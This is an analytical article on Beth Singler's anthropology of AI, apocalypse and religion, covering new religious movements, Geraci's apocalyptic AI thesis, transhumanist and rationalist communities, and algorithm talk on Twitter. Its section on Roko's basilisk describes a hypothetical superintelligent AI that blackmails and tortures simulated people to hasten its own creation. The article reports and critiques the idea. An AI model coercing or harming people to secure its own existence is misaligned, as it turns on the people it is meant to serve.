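# Beth Singler's anthropology of artificial intelligence, apocalypse and religion

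## From new religious movements to artificial intelligence, 2011 to 2017

Beth Singler is an anthropologist who studies how people talk about artificial intelligence (AI) in religious terms. She trained at the University of Cambridge as a scholar of new religious movements, the term academics generally prefer to "cult" for recently founded religious groups. She turned to AI in 2016, became a research fellow at Homerton College, Cambridge, in 2018, and became assistant professor in digital religion at the University of Zurich in 2022. Her subjects include churches that use robots and people who find something divine in a chatbot. She has also written a good deal about people who reject religion but still describe the future of AI as a story of salvation or the end of the world.

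In Singler's work, "AI" covers popular ideas about the technology as well as the branch of computer science. In *Artificial Intelligence and Religion*, an interview for the Religious Studies Project podcast, Singler and Cotter (2020) discussed how loosely people use the term. Singler mentioned a friend who believed that her car had AI because its doors unlocked when she approached with the key. Although an engineer would correct the friend, Singler treats the belief as data because such loose ideas shape the public's hopes and fears about the technology. These ideas were also most of what an anthropologist could observe when she began studying AI. In *Introductory Speech*, Singler (2025) recalled that AI in 2016 seemed to exist only in laboratories and that ordinary users had very little contact with it.

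### The Indigo Children and the Jedi

Since her first degree, Singler had been interested in religions that people knowingly create. Her curriculum vitae lists an undergraduate thesis on the invention of modern pagan witchcraft and a master's thesis on "creating religion" in the online pro-ana movement, which centres on anorexia. Her doctorate, from 2011 to 2016, was on the Indigo Children.

The Indigo Child is an idea from the New Age movement, a loose network of spiritual teachers and seekers with roots in spiritualism and Theosophy. According to *My Brother, the Insect* (Singler, 2015), a self-described psychic named Nancy Ann Tappe began to see children with indigo auras in the late 1970s and took the colour as a sign of a new stage in humanity's spiritual evolution. These children were supposed to be psychic, sensitive and good with technology, and to have come to bring about a general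 awakening. In 1999 Lee Carroll and Jan Tober, also psychics and therapists, published a book that explained the children's social and medical difficulties as signs of their true nature. Some parents and adults have since reinterpreted diagnoses of autism or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in the same way.

Believers seldom lived near one another, so Singler studied them online and at events. She used digital ethnography, the study of a community by observing, and sometimes joining, its life online. Between October 2011 and October 2014 she followed public forums such as Indigosociety.com, asked there for interviews, and held them in person or over Skype. She also went to events, where she meditated, received psychic readings and, with several hundred others in London, called on the Archangel Michael to protect her aura. Some of her informants diagnosed her as an Indigo Child. She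 told them that she was an agnostic with a past in the New Age movement, having once worked in the shop of an "Esoteric Centre". She acknowledged that digital ethnography misses people who read a page but never comment on it.

Nothing supernatural happened to Singler in those three years. She came to think she had been looking in the wrong place, because for this community the extraordinary thing was the Indigo Child's own identity. Julian, an informant who ran a discussion group in Fulham, compared spiritual reality to extra frames slipped into a film, and counted himself among the very few people who can see them. Members recognised such claims in one another, and Singler describes the community as a collective of diagnosticians. This kind of identity forms through talk, which a researcher can observe on a forum.

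Jediism began as a joke. After an online campaign to ridicule the 2001 census for asking about religion, 390,127 people gave theirs as Jedi, the order of knights in the *Star Wars* films. In 2011, 176,632 did. The Office for National Statistics counted them all as having no religion, and most were probably joking. But Singler estimated that about 2,000 people in the UK formed a vocal Jedi community, according to a University of Cambridge feature on her research. They borrowed from Daoism, Buddhism and Catholicism to fill gaps left by the films, and worked out online how a master in Texas might train an apprentice in Bavaria.

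Her article on the censuses, *SEE MOM IT IS REAL* (2014), starts from three ways in which new religions seek legitimacy: appeals to reason, to tradition and to a leader's charisma. It disputes the view that openly invented religions are at a disadvantage in seeking legitimacy. She later told Cotter that the process works like a snowball, because the more people talk about a thing, the more legitimate it seems, even when many of them are joking. The census figures fit this only partly. The number of people recorded as Jedi fell by more than half in a decade, so if the joke gave Jediism any standing, it did so only for a small core of practitioners.

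Singler declines to settle whether Jediism is "really" a religion. She sets aside whether a belief is true, a step anthropologists call bracketing, and describes what believers do. Seen this way, she told the university, religious movements are all "equally rational" responses to people's hopes and to social pressure and change. That judgement explains why people take up beliefs but leaves open whether the beliefs are correct. This hardly matters for the study of Jedi, but it matters more for a forecast about machines, which events may confirm or refute.

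### A vocabulary for secular believers

In February 2016 Singler joined the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion in Cambridge to work on the Templeton-funded project "Human Identity in an Age of Nearly Human Machines". Her colleagues were John Wyatt, a biomedical ethicist, and Peter Robinson, a computer scientist. In an interview from that year, the Faraday Institute's *Pain in the Machine*, she explained the move by saying that she was "a huge geek" and that people were now reacting to AI in the same online spaces as the groups in her doctoral research. Those groups, she said, had existed mainly online and had taken a strong interest in science and technology, though often in a form that others would call pseudoscience.

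Two communities became important to her, the transhumanists and the rationalists. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome ageing, suffering and other human limits, and some hope to escape death by copying their minds into computers. The rationalists are the community around LessWrong, a forum that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded to improve human reasoning. They worry about existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and above all about advanced AI. Both groups discuss the singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and changes the world in ways no one can forecast. Singler distinguishes the singularity from artificial general intelligence, a machine as versatile as a human mind, and superintelligence, a machine that surpasses one, although people often use those terms in its place.

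Some transhumanist groups, such as the Turing Church, call themselves churches. Others prefer "un-religion", and a few say openly that they use religious forms to win people over to transhumanist ideas. Singler asked Cotter "who gets to decide" whether such groups are really religious, a question that the Jedi had already raised.

Most rationalists would refuse the label, so Singler turned to implicit religion. Edward Bailey, an Anglican priest and scholar of religion, developed this concept to describe commitments and practices that work like religion in self-described secular settings. He offered three criteria. The first is commitment, something to which people bind themselves. The second is "integrating foci", the things that hold a person's or group's life together. The third is intensive concerns with extensive effects, meaning that what people care about most deeply also governs how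 they behave elsewhere. A supporter's devotion to a football club may meet all three, and so may a career or a marriage. This breadth helps scholars notice likenesses, but it also makes calling a community implicitly religious a modest finding. It describes how members hold their commitments, and gives little indication of whether they believe in anything supernatural or false.

Singler first applied the idea to AI at a conference in May 2016, in a paper on Roko's basilisk, a LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people. Singler (2018) gave a broader reason for such research in *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence and Religion for the Religious Studies Scholar*, published in the journal *Implicit Religion*. She argued that it was needed because AI will disrupt society, and religion and society are too closely intertwined for one to change without the other.

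Singler uses the word "entanglement" for the way religion and AI shape each other. She took the term from Courtney Bender, a sociologist whose study of American spirituality she had already cited in her work on the Indigo Children. Religion influences ideas about AI when an atheist programmer imagines a future AI as a single, all-powerful being on the model of the Abrahamic God. AI also influences religion, as when the Church of England releases a program that lets Amazon's voice assistant recite the Lord's Prayer.

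All this fits poorly with the secularisation thesis, the claim that religion declines as science, technology and modern institutions advance. Singler told Cotter that the Enlightenment had less effect than people like to think. Her cases bear on a stronger version of the thesis, which holds that religious ways of thinking disappear along with congregations. They do not challenge the plainest evidence for the thesis, falling church membership and attendance in many rich countries.

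Scientists have objected that Singler's handful of conversations is not a data set. She accepts this, and says she aims to find moments when an entanglement becomes clearly visible. Such evidence can show that a way of talking exists and how it works, but not how common it is.

### Robert Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Others had noticed religious patterns in talk about AI before Singler. Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies at Manhattan College in New York, set out the leading account in essays from 2006 onwards and in the book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010).

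In everyday English an apocalypse is a catastrophe, but Geraci and Robinson (2019) point out in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* that the word properly means a text that reports a divine revelation or unveiling. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as the Book of Revelation, promised that a perfect world would soon replace a corrupt one, which was good news to the faithful. Apocalypticism, the expectation that the present world will soon end or be transformed, therefore covers hope as well as dread. Eschatology is the wider term for any doctrine or story about the last things.

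Geraci's evidence comes from popular science, chiefly the books of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. They forecast that computer hardware will improve exponentially until machines equal the human mind and, soon afterwards, far surpass it. They expect that humans will be able to keep up only by merging with the machines, and that the resulting posthuman society will then spread through the universe in what Moravec calls a "Mind Fire".

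Geraci finds four features of the old apocalypses in this story. The world divides in two, with mind, software and machine on one side and body, hardware and biology on the other. People are alienated because they live on the wrong side, where brains learn slowly and bodies die. A glorious new world of computation will end that alienation. People will enter it in a new form by uploading their minds, much as the resurrected receive new bodies in Christian teaching. Geraci also finds a similar order of events. In the books of Moravec and Kurzweil, technology makes a paradise on earth before it ends biological life, just as Christ in Revelation reigns on earth for a thousand years before God destroys it and creates the New Jerusalem.

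The match is close, but it is based on a few authors writing for a general audience. It also doesn't show whether they are right. Moravec and Kurzweil argue from trends in computing, so their forecast has to be judged by those trends and what follows from them. Syed Mustafa Ali, a contributor to the same symposium, criticized Geraci's analysis for leaving out the history and politics of race and colonialism.

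Singler accepts much of Geraci's reading. She told Cotter that even aggressively atheist speakers use religious templates from their culture to fill in their picture of AI. But she works mainly with people in conversation, many of whom have written no book, and she gives despair as much attention as hope. In August 2016 she gave a paper in Belfast that compared "existential hope" with "existential distress" among transhumanists and apocalyptic AI groups, and she went on to argue that anxiety lies at the root of both. She is also less certain than Geraci about causes. He traces a borrowing from particular scriptures, while she has wondered whether something in people always leads them back to the same large questions and similar answers, and says she does not know.

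### Pain in the Machine

Her best-known work from the Faraday years is *Pain in the Machine*, a 12-minute film that appeared on 31 October 2016. It is about whether robots could feel pain and whether they should. Singler, who had worked as a freelance script editor before her doctorate, made it with Ewan St John Smith, a Cambridge pharmacologist who studies pain, and with Colin Ramsay and James Uren of the production company Little Dragon Films. Cambridge Shorts, a Wellcome Trust-supported scheme for early-career researchers, funded the film with £4,000.

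The film opens with a woman who loses patience with her robot vacuum cleaner and kicks it down the stairs. Scientists and philosophers then discuss the question between clips from science fiction. A car can already detect and avoid an obstacle, but as the University of Cambridge's *Pain in the machine* explains, human pain has an emotional side that such a reflex lacks. Motherboard's *Why Robots Need to Feel Pain* quotes two of the speakers. The neuroscientist Ben Seymour says some people regard pain as the pinnacle of consciousness because it puts us most closely in touch with our own mortality. Marta Halina, a philosopher of cognitive science, argues that humans seem to be very complex machines made of biological material. If so, engineers might one day build equally complex machines that can feel pain, and more complex ones with experiences that humans cannot imagine.

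Halina's conclusion depends on the contested premise that the right kind of complexity is enough to produce feeling in any material. One argument for building such a machine is that pain protects a body from damage and might protect a robot too. One objection, which Singler says came up repeatedly while she was making the film, is that a machine that truly suffered would add to the suffering in the world.

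In the Faraday interview, Singler said that it may never be possible to prove what a machine feels, but that people will infer pain anyway, especially from a machine that says it is in pain. Her example was footage of engineers shoving Boston Dynamics prototype robots. Nothing in those robots could even remotely count as pain, yet viewers responded as if they were watching abuse. She was more concerned that people might go on treating machines as objects even if the machines reached human intelligence, repeating what Western societies had done to animals and to other peoples whom they judged less intelligent.

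The film had nearly 12,000 views on YouTube within weeks. In November 2017 it won the Arts and Humanities Research Council's award for best research film of the year, which included £2,000 towards the next film. By then the Faraday Institute was paying for three more, on companion robots, on how to make a robot "good", and on consciousness and personhood. In a 2017 interview with the University of Cambridge, Singler said that science fiction, which the films draw on, introduces many people to new technology but tends to offer only utopia or dystopia because its plots need conflict.

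The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence addressed the same problem in its report, *AI in the UK* (2018), which has a chapter on public understanding. Many researchers told the committee that Hollywood and the press had given people an unduly dark view of AI. A survey for the Royal Society had found that 76 per cent of respondents had heard of computers that recognise speech and answer questions, but only 9 per cent had heard the term "machine learning". The committee concluded that the government should explain the risks while building public trust, rather than try to promote an entirely positive picture.

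According to her curriculum vitae, Singler gave evidence to this inquiry. The committee's note of its visit to Cambridge on 16 November 2017 records a presentation on three of the films, *Pain in the Machine*, *Good in the Machine* and *Ghost in the Machine*. According to the note, her team released each film with a survey and used the answers as quantitative data on public opinion. The respondents had chosen to watch a film about AI and fill in a survey, so their answers are a poor guide to wider public opinion.

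## Rationalists and transhumanists, 2016 to 2019

Singler published her main articles on the rationalists and transhumanists in 2017 and 2019. Both discuss Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on LessWrong in July 2010. Roko argued that a future AI might punish people who knew it could exist but did not help create it. Readers named the argument after the basilisk, a legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because merely hearing the argument was supposed to put a person in danger.

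### The argument step by step

Roko combined two of Yudkowsky's ideas, "coherent extrapolated volition" and timeless decision theory. The first is a goal for a superintelligent AI, roughly what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. The second concerns choices by agents whose decisions are linked even though neither decision causes the other.

On its reference page about the basilisk, LessWrong explains such links with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Under causal decision theory, the standard account, a player should defect, because that pays more whatever the other player does. But if the other player is an exact copy, both will make the same move, so they will get either $10 each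 or $1 each, and cooperating is better. On Yudkowsky's theory, two agents who know enough about each other's reasoning can cooperate this way even if they live centuries apart.

Roko applied the same reasoning to blackmail:

1. A superintelligent AI with humanity's values could prevent a vast amount of death and suffering, so it would want to exist as early as possible.
2. It would exist sooner if people who knew about existential risks gave more money to the work. Roko's standard was all of their disposable income.
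3. The AI cannot change the past, but people in the past can try to predict what it will do. If they expect it to punish those who held back, they have a reason to give.
4. The AI might therefore commit itself to punishing them.
5. The threat can only influence people who foresee it, so those who have thought about the argument are the likeliest targets.

Many of the people concerned would be dead by then. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, a hostile but detailed account, explains that the AI could punish simulated copies of them, and that Yudkowsky regards an exact copy of a person as the same person. Roko admitted that the punishment would be unjust, but called the injustice "oh-so-very utilitarian". Utilitarians judge an act by how much well-being it produces overall, and the AI would hurt some people to save many more.

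The post also described a way out for donors, who could buy a lottery ticket and commit to giving any winnings to AI research. Under the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky accepts, some version of the buyer would win in another branch of reality and make the promised donation.

Yudkowsky deleted the post within hours and banned discussion of it for about five years, which made it famous. In 2014 the magazine *Slate* called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". By 2018 it had appeared in celebrity news. The Conversation's *Elon Musk, Grimes, and the philosophical thought experiment that brought them together* describes how Musk looked up a pun on "Rococo" and the basilisk and found that the musician Grimes had already used it in a video.

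### Pascal's wager

Singler's article *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (2017) describes how the thought experiment draws on older religious arguments. The closest is the wager of the seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal. *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?*, a Last Word on Nothing blog article that quotes Singler, lays out the wager's four outcomes. A believer does well if God exists and loses little otherwise, while an unbeliever goes to hell if God exists and is safe otherwise. Belief is therefore the prudent bet, even for someone who thinks God is unlikely to exist.

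Singler also finds implicit religion in the way people imagine the singularity. The word usually refers to an event, but in this story it becomes a being that has purposes and judges individuals. Her other main point is that the rationalists describe their aim as perfecting human reasoning, and contrast it with religion, which they deride, and with the aims of "Goddists". In her 2016 conference proposal for the paper, she called this "moral boundary making" between the religious and the secular. Among rationalists, calling an idea religious means accusing someone of thinking badly, so it is awkward for the community when its own members produce an argument with a judge and a hell.

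In the same proposal, Singler said the paper would not debate the thought experiment's logic or validity. She had taken this approach to the Jedi too, and it suits a study of how a community talks. But how closely two arguments resemble each other depends partly on their logic, and a small calculation helps show where they differ.

Suppose that complying, whether by going to church or by funding AI research, reduces a person's well-being by 10 units. Punishment reduces it by 1,000,000 units, and the chance that the punisher will ever exist is 1 in 1,000. The basilisk's case has one more unknown, *q*, the chance that the AI would carry out its threat.

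| Expected loss for someone who | Pascal's wager | Roko's basilisk |
|---|---|---|
| complies | 10 | 10 |
| knows the argument and refuses | 1,000 | 1,000 × *q* |
| has never heard the argument | 1,000 | 0 |

Both arguments multiply a small probability by an enormous penalty, and if *q* is 1, both imply that a person who knows them should comply. Pascal's argument assumes that God will judge, but an AI would need a reason to use resources on punishing people for choices they can no longer change. If *q* is below 1 in 100, refusing is the better choice. If the punishment were eternal, and so infinitely bad, any chance above zero would outweigh the burden of complying. A critic would then have to argue that the chance is exactly zero, or that some other possible AI might punish people for helping.

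A larger difference, shown in the last row of the table, is who is in danger. In this simple form of the wager, unbelievers are in danger whether or not they have heard of it, so explaining it to them is a kindness, because they can then accept a loss of 10 to avoid an expected loss of 1,000. The basilisk threatens only people who know about it, so by his own reasoning Roko harmed his readers by telling them.

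Singler has reservations about this sort of arithmetic. Discussing why utilitarianism appeals to people in technology, she told The Last Word on Nothing that its emphasis on numbers "can elide the messier aspects of human experience".

### The rationalists' reply

Most people on LessWrong rejected the argument, chiefly because they thought *q* was close to zero. Once the AI exists, torturing people for what they did earlier would waste resources and gain it nothing. Yudkowsky added that acausal deals, which are deals between parties who cannot affect each other, require each side to know the other's reasoning in great detail. No human knows a future AI's reasoning that well. The AI would also do better to let people believe in the threat without carrying it out. A sensible person would refuse to give in to blackmail, which removes the motive for attempting it. These arguments are informal,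 and LessWrong concedes that nobody had formally solved the problem of defining a blackmail-free equilibrium.

In the community's 2016 survey, 1,469 people answered a question about Roko's argument. Of these, 72 per cent said it was incorrect, and 23 per cent thought it correct but said that, for other reasons, its conclusions did not apply. Only 75 people, or 5 per cent, called it correct without qualification, and eight of those had said they did not know what the basilisk was.

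Outsiders often took the ban as proof that LessWrong believed in the basilisk. Yudkowsky attributed it to his general policy on information hazards, ideas that may harm the people who learn them. He wrote in 2014 that he had never thought Roko was right, but had feared that some variant of the idea might work and saw no benefit to anyone in reading about it. His comment at the time was much less calm, and in it he told Roko in capital letters that thinking in detail about such an AI was the only thing that could give it a motive to carry out the blackmail. The outsiders were therefore wrong about Roko's version of the argument, though they were right that Yudkowsky took that kind of danger seriously.

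They also tended to mistake Roko's purpose, which was to object to Yudkowsky's plan. He reasoned that nobody should build an AI that followed humanity's extrapolated wishes if it would torment the people who had tried to help. In the comments he proposed replacing its goal with one that "can't use negative incentives" against people working to reduce existential risk.

Singler leaves this out of the summary in her 2019 article. She presents the threat as a motive to work towards the AI, and writes that LessWrong users could choose to help with "the creation of the very being that threatens them". For the basilisk she cites RationalWiki, whose editors, according to LessWrong, wrongly thought that Roko was promoting Yudkowsky's programme. However, she had noted in her 2016 proposal that many members dismissed the argument.

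The omission affects her comparison with Pascal, because his readers cannot choose what kind of God exists, whereas Roko was writing for people who hoped to design the AI and could choose a different design. Her reading still has some support in the post, since the lottery ticket was a scheme for satisfying the AI. When a commenter asked Roko whether he was really doing this, he answered "sure", according to RationalWiki.

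Singler's evidence that the post caused distress is also thin. She relies on Yudkowsky's statement, when he deleted the post, that it had caused "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers. He was angry at the time and gave no details. Roko had reported that one person at the Singularity Institute, the AI research group Yudkowsky co-founded, had suffered "terrible nightmares" about the idea. Roko later wrote that he wished he had never come across any of the ideas that led to the post. That is first-hand testimony, but from only one man, who had just quarrelled publicly with Yudkowsky, the forum's founder.

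In the 2016 survey, 1,518 people reported the longest time they had spent worrying about the basilisk. Of these, 714 had never worried, 711 had worried for an hour or less, and 93 had worried for a day or more, including six who had worried for at least nine months. The survey came almost six years after the post, and anyone badly hurt by the episode might have left the community by then. Even so, the figures suggest that a few people were seriously distressed and many more were briefly uneasy, which is much less than the panic of the popular story.

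### Existential hope and existential despair

Singler's second article, *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019), appeared in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science. It discusses LessWrong alongside a transhumanist conference she attended in March 2016.

A student philosophical society held the two-day conference at an old British university. The society's Facebook group had 681 members, but Singler estimated the active membership at the conference at about 60. She counted roughly four men to each woman on the first day, and the ratio was much the same on the second. Most of those attending were young white men studying philosophy, science or engineering. She took part in the discussions and joined a group for newcomers, although she already knew the ideas. To protect the participants, she withheld the names of the society and the university.

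On LessWrong she mainly read without posting. She cites the forum's 2016 survey, in which 84.2 per cent of those who answered the question on religious views had none. Only 29.9 per cent came from families without religion, so most members had probably grown up around it. This makes her suggestion that they draw on religious patterns more plausible, but doesn't prove it. In a much smaller survey, *2022 Survey Results*, 70.5 per cent of respondents chose "atheist and not spiritual".

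Singler calls her approach an "anthropology of anxiety". She looks for incidents of fear, describes the form they take, and asks what in the surrounding culture has shaped them. One example comes from the Druze, a Middle Eastern religious community that believes in reincarnation. A Druze child who is afraid of water may explain that he drowned in an earlier life. Someone who didn't know about this belief could see the child's fear but would not understand his explanation. Singler wants to study fears of AI in the same way, together with the films, stories and religious ideas that people bring to them.

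She chose the conference as an example of existential hope, the expectation that technology will bring a much better form of existence. LessWrong was her example of existential despair, the expectation that technology will bring domination or suffering. She argues that anxiety underlies both, because people who long for a perfect future are usually troubled by the present.

Two cases picked to illustrate hope and despair can show that both moods exist among people who reject religion, but not how common they are or that anxiety has the "intrinsic role" in ideas of an AI apocalypse that the article's abstract claims. If hope and despair both count as signs of anxiety, it is hard to say what evidence would count against that claim. The comparison is also uneven. Singler spent two days in a room with one group, but she studied the other by reading its posts and concentrated on its most notorious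 episode, which was by then several years old.

#### The conference and "the good"

Hope at the conference came mainly from a speaker whom Singler calls E, the leader of a transhumanist organisation. E spoke of "a strong ethical imperative to eliminate unpleasant experiences in sentient beings", arguing that evolution had left humans greedy and discontented and that technology might raise their normal level of happiness from birth. Audience members brought up *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that keeps its lower classes content with a drug. E replied that Huxley's society was stagnant, whereas happier people would be more active and want to explore. The discussion moved on to posthumans who would leave Earth, and participants spoke of the planet as disposable.

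Singler interprets this talk as a version of the older apocalypses that Geraci described, with technology in God's place. She also notes that E wanted action, telling the young academics present that they should "not just be writing articles in journals". She sees such a forecast as partly a moral judgement on the present, and warns that a scholar who asks only whether the prophecy came true will miss that judgement.

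The society was looking for a single rule to guide all other ethical decisions. In the newcomers' group, Singler suggested that this search for the ultimate ground of "the good" sounded rather like theologians talking about God. The members strongly denied it. She does not give their reasons, and goes on to argue that transhumanists still draw on religious language, "perhaps unconsciously".

If people don't notice an influence, their denying it is weak evidence against it. But Singler's claim still needs support, and the likeness alone provides little. Philosophers have looked for the foundation of morality both with and without God. Plato wrote about the Form of the Good centuries before there were Christian theologians, who later borrowed from him. A philosophical society that talks about the good may simply be doing philosophy. Her case would be stronger if she could show members using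 an idea that makes sense only in a religious setting.

#### Mind out of place

Singler also looked for despair outside LessWrong, in Twitter reactions to a 2018 video of Atlas, a humanoid robot made by Boston Dynamics, leaping over obstacles. One person wrote "Kill it now". Others mentioned Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, or asked how long the robot could chase someone before it ran out of power. Singler found that such posts tended to be short and fearful, to borrow from science fiction, and to use memes. LessWrong users wrote long philosophical arguments, but she thinks they contain similar fears. Some of the tweets were plainly jokes, and someone who only reads them cannot easily tell whether the people joking were also afraid.

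To explain the fear, she adapts an idea from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who described dirt as "matter out of place" in *Purity and Danger* (1966). Shoes are not dirty in themselves, but they are dirty on a dining table because they break the expected order. Singler proposes that AI causes anxiety as "mind out of place", when people perceive a mind where they do not expect one. The basilisk is an extreme case because it seems to influence people now although it does not yet exist.

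The idea explains well why people shudder at a robot that moves like a person. It explains less well an event that Singler herself describes. During the conference, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo was beating the Go champion Lee Sedol. One person on Twitter watched a whole game and wrote "NOW I'm scared". A speaker at the conference was delighted because he had won a bet on when it would happen. Both had seen a machine succeed at something that people associate with human minds, so the misplaced mind cannot by itself explain why only one of them was afraid. Fear of the basilisk also has a simpler explanation, since the story threatens its readers with torture.

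#### Pledges and tithes

Singler argues that apocalyptic ideas lead people to act as well as to feel. Her best-documented example is effective altruism, a movement that overlaps with LessWrong and tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. Members can pledge to give at least 10 per cent of their income, until they retire or die, to whichever organisations can use it most effectively to improve others' lives. The pledge has no legal force, but members can report their giving each year, and the movement speaks of beneficial peer pressure. Singler calls this "secular tithing", after the tenth of income that Christians traditionally gave to the church.

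The pledge closely resembles a tithe, even in the percentage, though Singler offers no evidence that the movement took the figure from tithing. The pledge also contains nothing about AI. People can keep it by giving the whole 10 per cent to buy mosquito nets, so it is better evidence about effective altruism than about fear of a superintelligence.

Singler's closest example of the basilisk changing someone's decision is a Twitter user who would choose not to have children if every child were going to suffer at the hands of such an AI. She also reports accusations that the argument was a way of raising money for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), and remarks that critics might compare such donations to the indulgences once sold by the Church. In the 2016 survey, people who thought Roko's argument was correct were about twice as likely as others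 to have donated to the institute. But they made up only about 5 per cent of those who answered the question and had given about 5 per cent of the money reported, so the institute had gained little from their belief.

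## Religious language and images in everyday talk about AI, 2020 to 2023

In 2020 Singler published one study of a phrase that people used on Twitter and another of a stock image of two hands. Both the phrase and the image are more casual material than the rationalists' long arguments.

### "Blessed by the algorithm"

A passenger who found an empty row on a long-haul flight tweeted, "I have been blessed by the algorithm". Singler came across the phrase while following public talk about AI on Twitter. In *Blessed by the algorithm*, Singler (2020) analysed 181 tweets containing the phrase, posted between 7 September 2014 and 9 October 2019. "The algorithm" usually meant the automated system that decides which videos or posts people see, or which driver gets a fare. Singler treats "algorithm" as interchangeable with "AI" because the people tweeting did.

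She sorted the tweets by hand into seven types. Nineteen tweets combined two types, so the right-hand column below counts those tweets twice.

| Type of tweet | This type only | Including mixed tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract ("Today, I have been blessed by the algorithm") | 54 | 55 |
| Success or failure in gig work | 33 | 36 |
| Success or failure of the user's own content | 31 | 40 |
| Good recommendations | 19 | 29 |
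| Specific religious elements | 15 | 26 |
| Negative | 7 | 10 |
| Science fiction references | 3 | 4 |

The earliest tweet was about Trident chewing gum, whose Facebook updates would be blessed "because Trident has money". Later users felt blessed when a video reached 10,000 views or when Spotify chose songs they liked.

Use of the phrase "blessed by the algorithm" peaked in March 2018, after Keith Coleman, a vice-president at Twitter, quoted a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft who had told him, "Today has been great. I've been blessed by the algorithm." Coleman wrote that he had "an eerie feeling" this might become a common way to describe a day. Lyft's drivers cannot see how the system assigns their jobs, and Singler suggests that this makes the system seem to have a will of its own. She adds that drivers and video makers have insecure incomes that depend on such systems.

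The explanation is plausible, but these tweets provide little support for it. In a footnote, Singler says that all 33 tweets in the gig-work group were retweets of Coleman's post with comments added. They record reactions to one driver whom an executive had overheard, and none is a driver's own account. The phrase also didn't catch on as Coleman had feared. Singler found only five examples in March 2020, although the pandemic was by then crowding out other subjects.

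Only 26 of the 181 tweets, or 14 per cent, have specific religious elements. One called computer monitors "the new altars", and another praised the algorithm's "serene, all knowing majesty". Singler argues that the tweets show people thinking about AI in an implicitly religious way. For the other 155, her argument depends largely on the word "blessed", which English speakers often use for ordinary good luck. She says the 54 abstract tweets leave room for a religious interpretation, but 32 of them were replies to posts about successful content or good recommendations, so the people who wrote them probably meant the same everyday luck.

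Since gods punish as well as reward, Singler also searched for "cursed by the algorithm" and found seven tweets from the same five years. Four were about the user's own content, one responded to Coleman's post and two were abstract. The small number is consistent with most people borrowing a familiar expression for good luck.

Her reading is more convincing where the tweets describe how the algorithm chooses. Randall Reed, a scholar of religion, had asked about a godlike AI, "how do we move a god?" Singler finds several answers in the tweets. A person can pay, pray, be lucky, be virtuous, be chosen or sell their soul. People have long given similar answers about winning divine favour, so the likeness goes beyond a single word. Some of the answers also describe the technology accurately, since companies can pay social media platforms to show their posts to more people.

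Reed also argued that a superintelligent AI might acquire godlike power, which would make the comparison more than a figure of speech. Singler replies that he underestimates how much such scenarios are products of an apocalyptic culture. Her reply addresses where the idea came from but not whether a machine could acquire such power, and tweets about playlists and taxi fares cannot settle that question.

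### Parody and the Turing Church

Singler expected readers to dismiss many of the tweets as jokes. She responds with the snowball effect she had described among the Jedi, and adds that the online conversation itself becomes a tradition that later believers can cite. She argues that new religious movements centred on AI build on a wider body of parody and metaphor that includes the tweets.

Her main example of such a movement is the Turing Church, which openly hopes to build gods. Its founder, Giulio Prisco, studied physics and computer science and worked as a manager at the European Space Agency, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Turing Church Timeline*. In 2008 he helped launch the Order of Cosmic Engineers, which called itself "the world's first UNreligion" and held its first large meeting inside the online game *World of Warcraft*. The Turing Church succeeded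 it in 2010. Its name comes from the Church-Turing thesis, a principle of computer science named after the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing.

The church has no fixed creed and holds no worship services. Members meet online to discuss ideas, and the leaders call themselves "editors" and "admins". Its Facebook group had 860 members in August 2019. On its website, the church predicted that humans would "find Gods, build Gods, become Gods" and use advanced science to resurrect the dead. By 2024 Prisco was more willing to use the word "religion". In *Irrational mechanics, draft Ch. 13* (Prisco, 2024), he gave his next book a subtitle containing the phrase "a futurist science & a new religion".

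Singler describes two kinds of god in Prisco's earlier book, *Tales of the Turing Church* (2018). The "Natural God" emerges when intelligent life in the universe gradually gains complete mastery of space and time. The "Sysop God", named after a computer system operator, runs the simulation we may be living in. The Sysop idea came from Yudkowsky, but other futurists disliked the comparison with God. One of them, Mitchell Howe, objected that a Sysop would not want worship, would take orders from mortals and might never exist. Prisco thinks most transhumanists react too quickly against anything that sounds religious, and has suggested using existing religions as "viral vectors" for new spiritual ideas.

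Singler thinks most of the tweets fit the Natural God, because only one recommends giving thanks to the simulation. But the comparison doesn't show that the tweets helped the movement. The Turing Church began four years before the first tweet in her collection. Three years after the article, she wrote that she knew of no AI religion that used the phrase. She still thought talk of AI gods might encourage people to use it, but called this "merely conjecture".

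Singler believes that both the tweets and the church are evidence against the secularisation thesis, which predicts that technological progress will push religion aside. People are applying religious ideas to some of the newest technology, and a few start religious movements around it. She is wary of saying that AI fills a "god-space", because that could imply that God has already left it, which is close to what the thesis claims. The term also makes religion look like a response to need alone, when desire or beauty may draw people to it.

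Religious words can outlive the beliefs behind them. "Goodbye" began as "God be with you", and atheists still say it. One Twitter user loved "blessed by the algorithm" because it was like "peace be with you in non religious tech speak". Singler quotes this tweet, but it could equally support the secularisation thesis. The Turing Church is a better counterexample to that thesis, since its members hope that engineering will give them what religions have promised, but it is very small.

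### The AI Creation Meme

Singler's other study from 2020 is about pictures that imitate Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*, the Sistine Chapel fresco in which God's finger almost touches Adam's. In the newer pictures, which Singler calls the AI Creation Meme, a human hand reaches towards a robotic or digital one. The European Commission used such a picture on its page for a group of AI experts.

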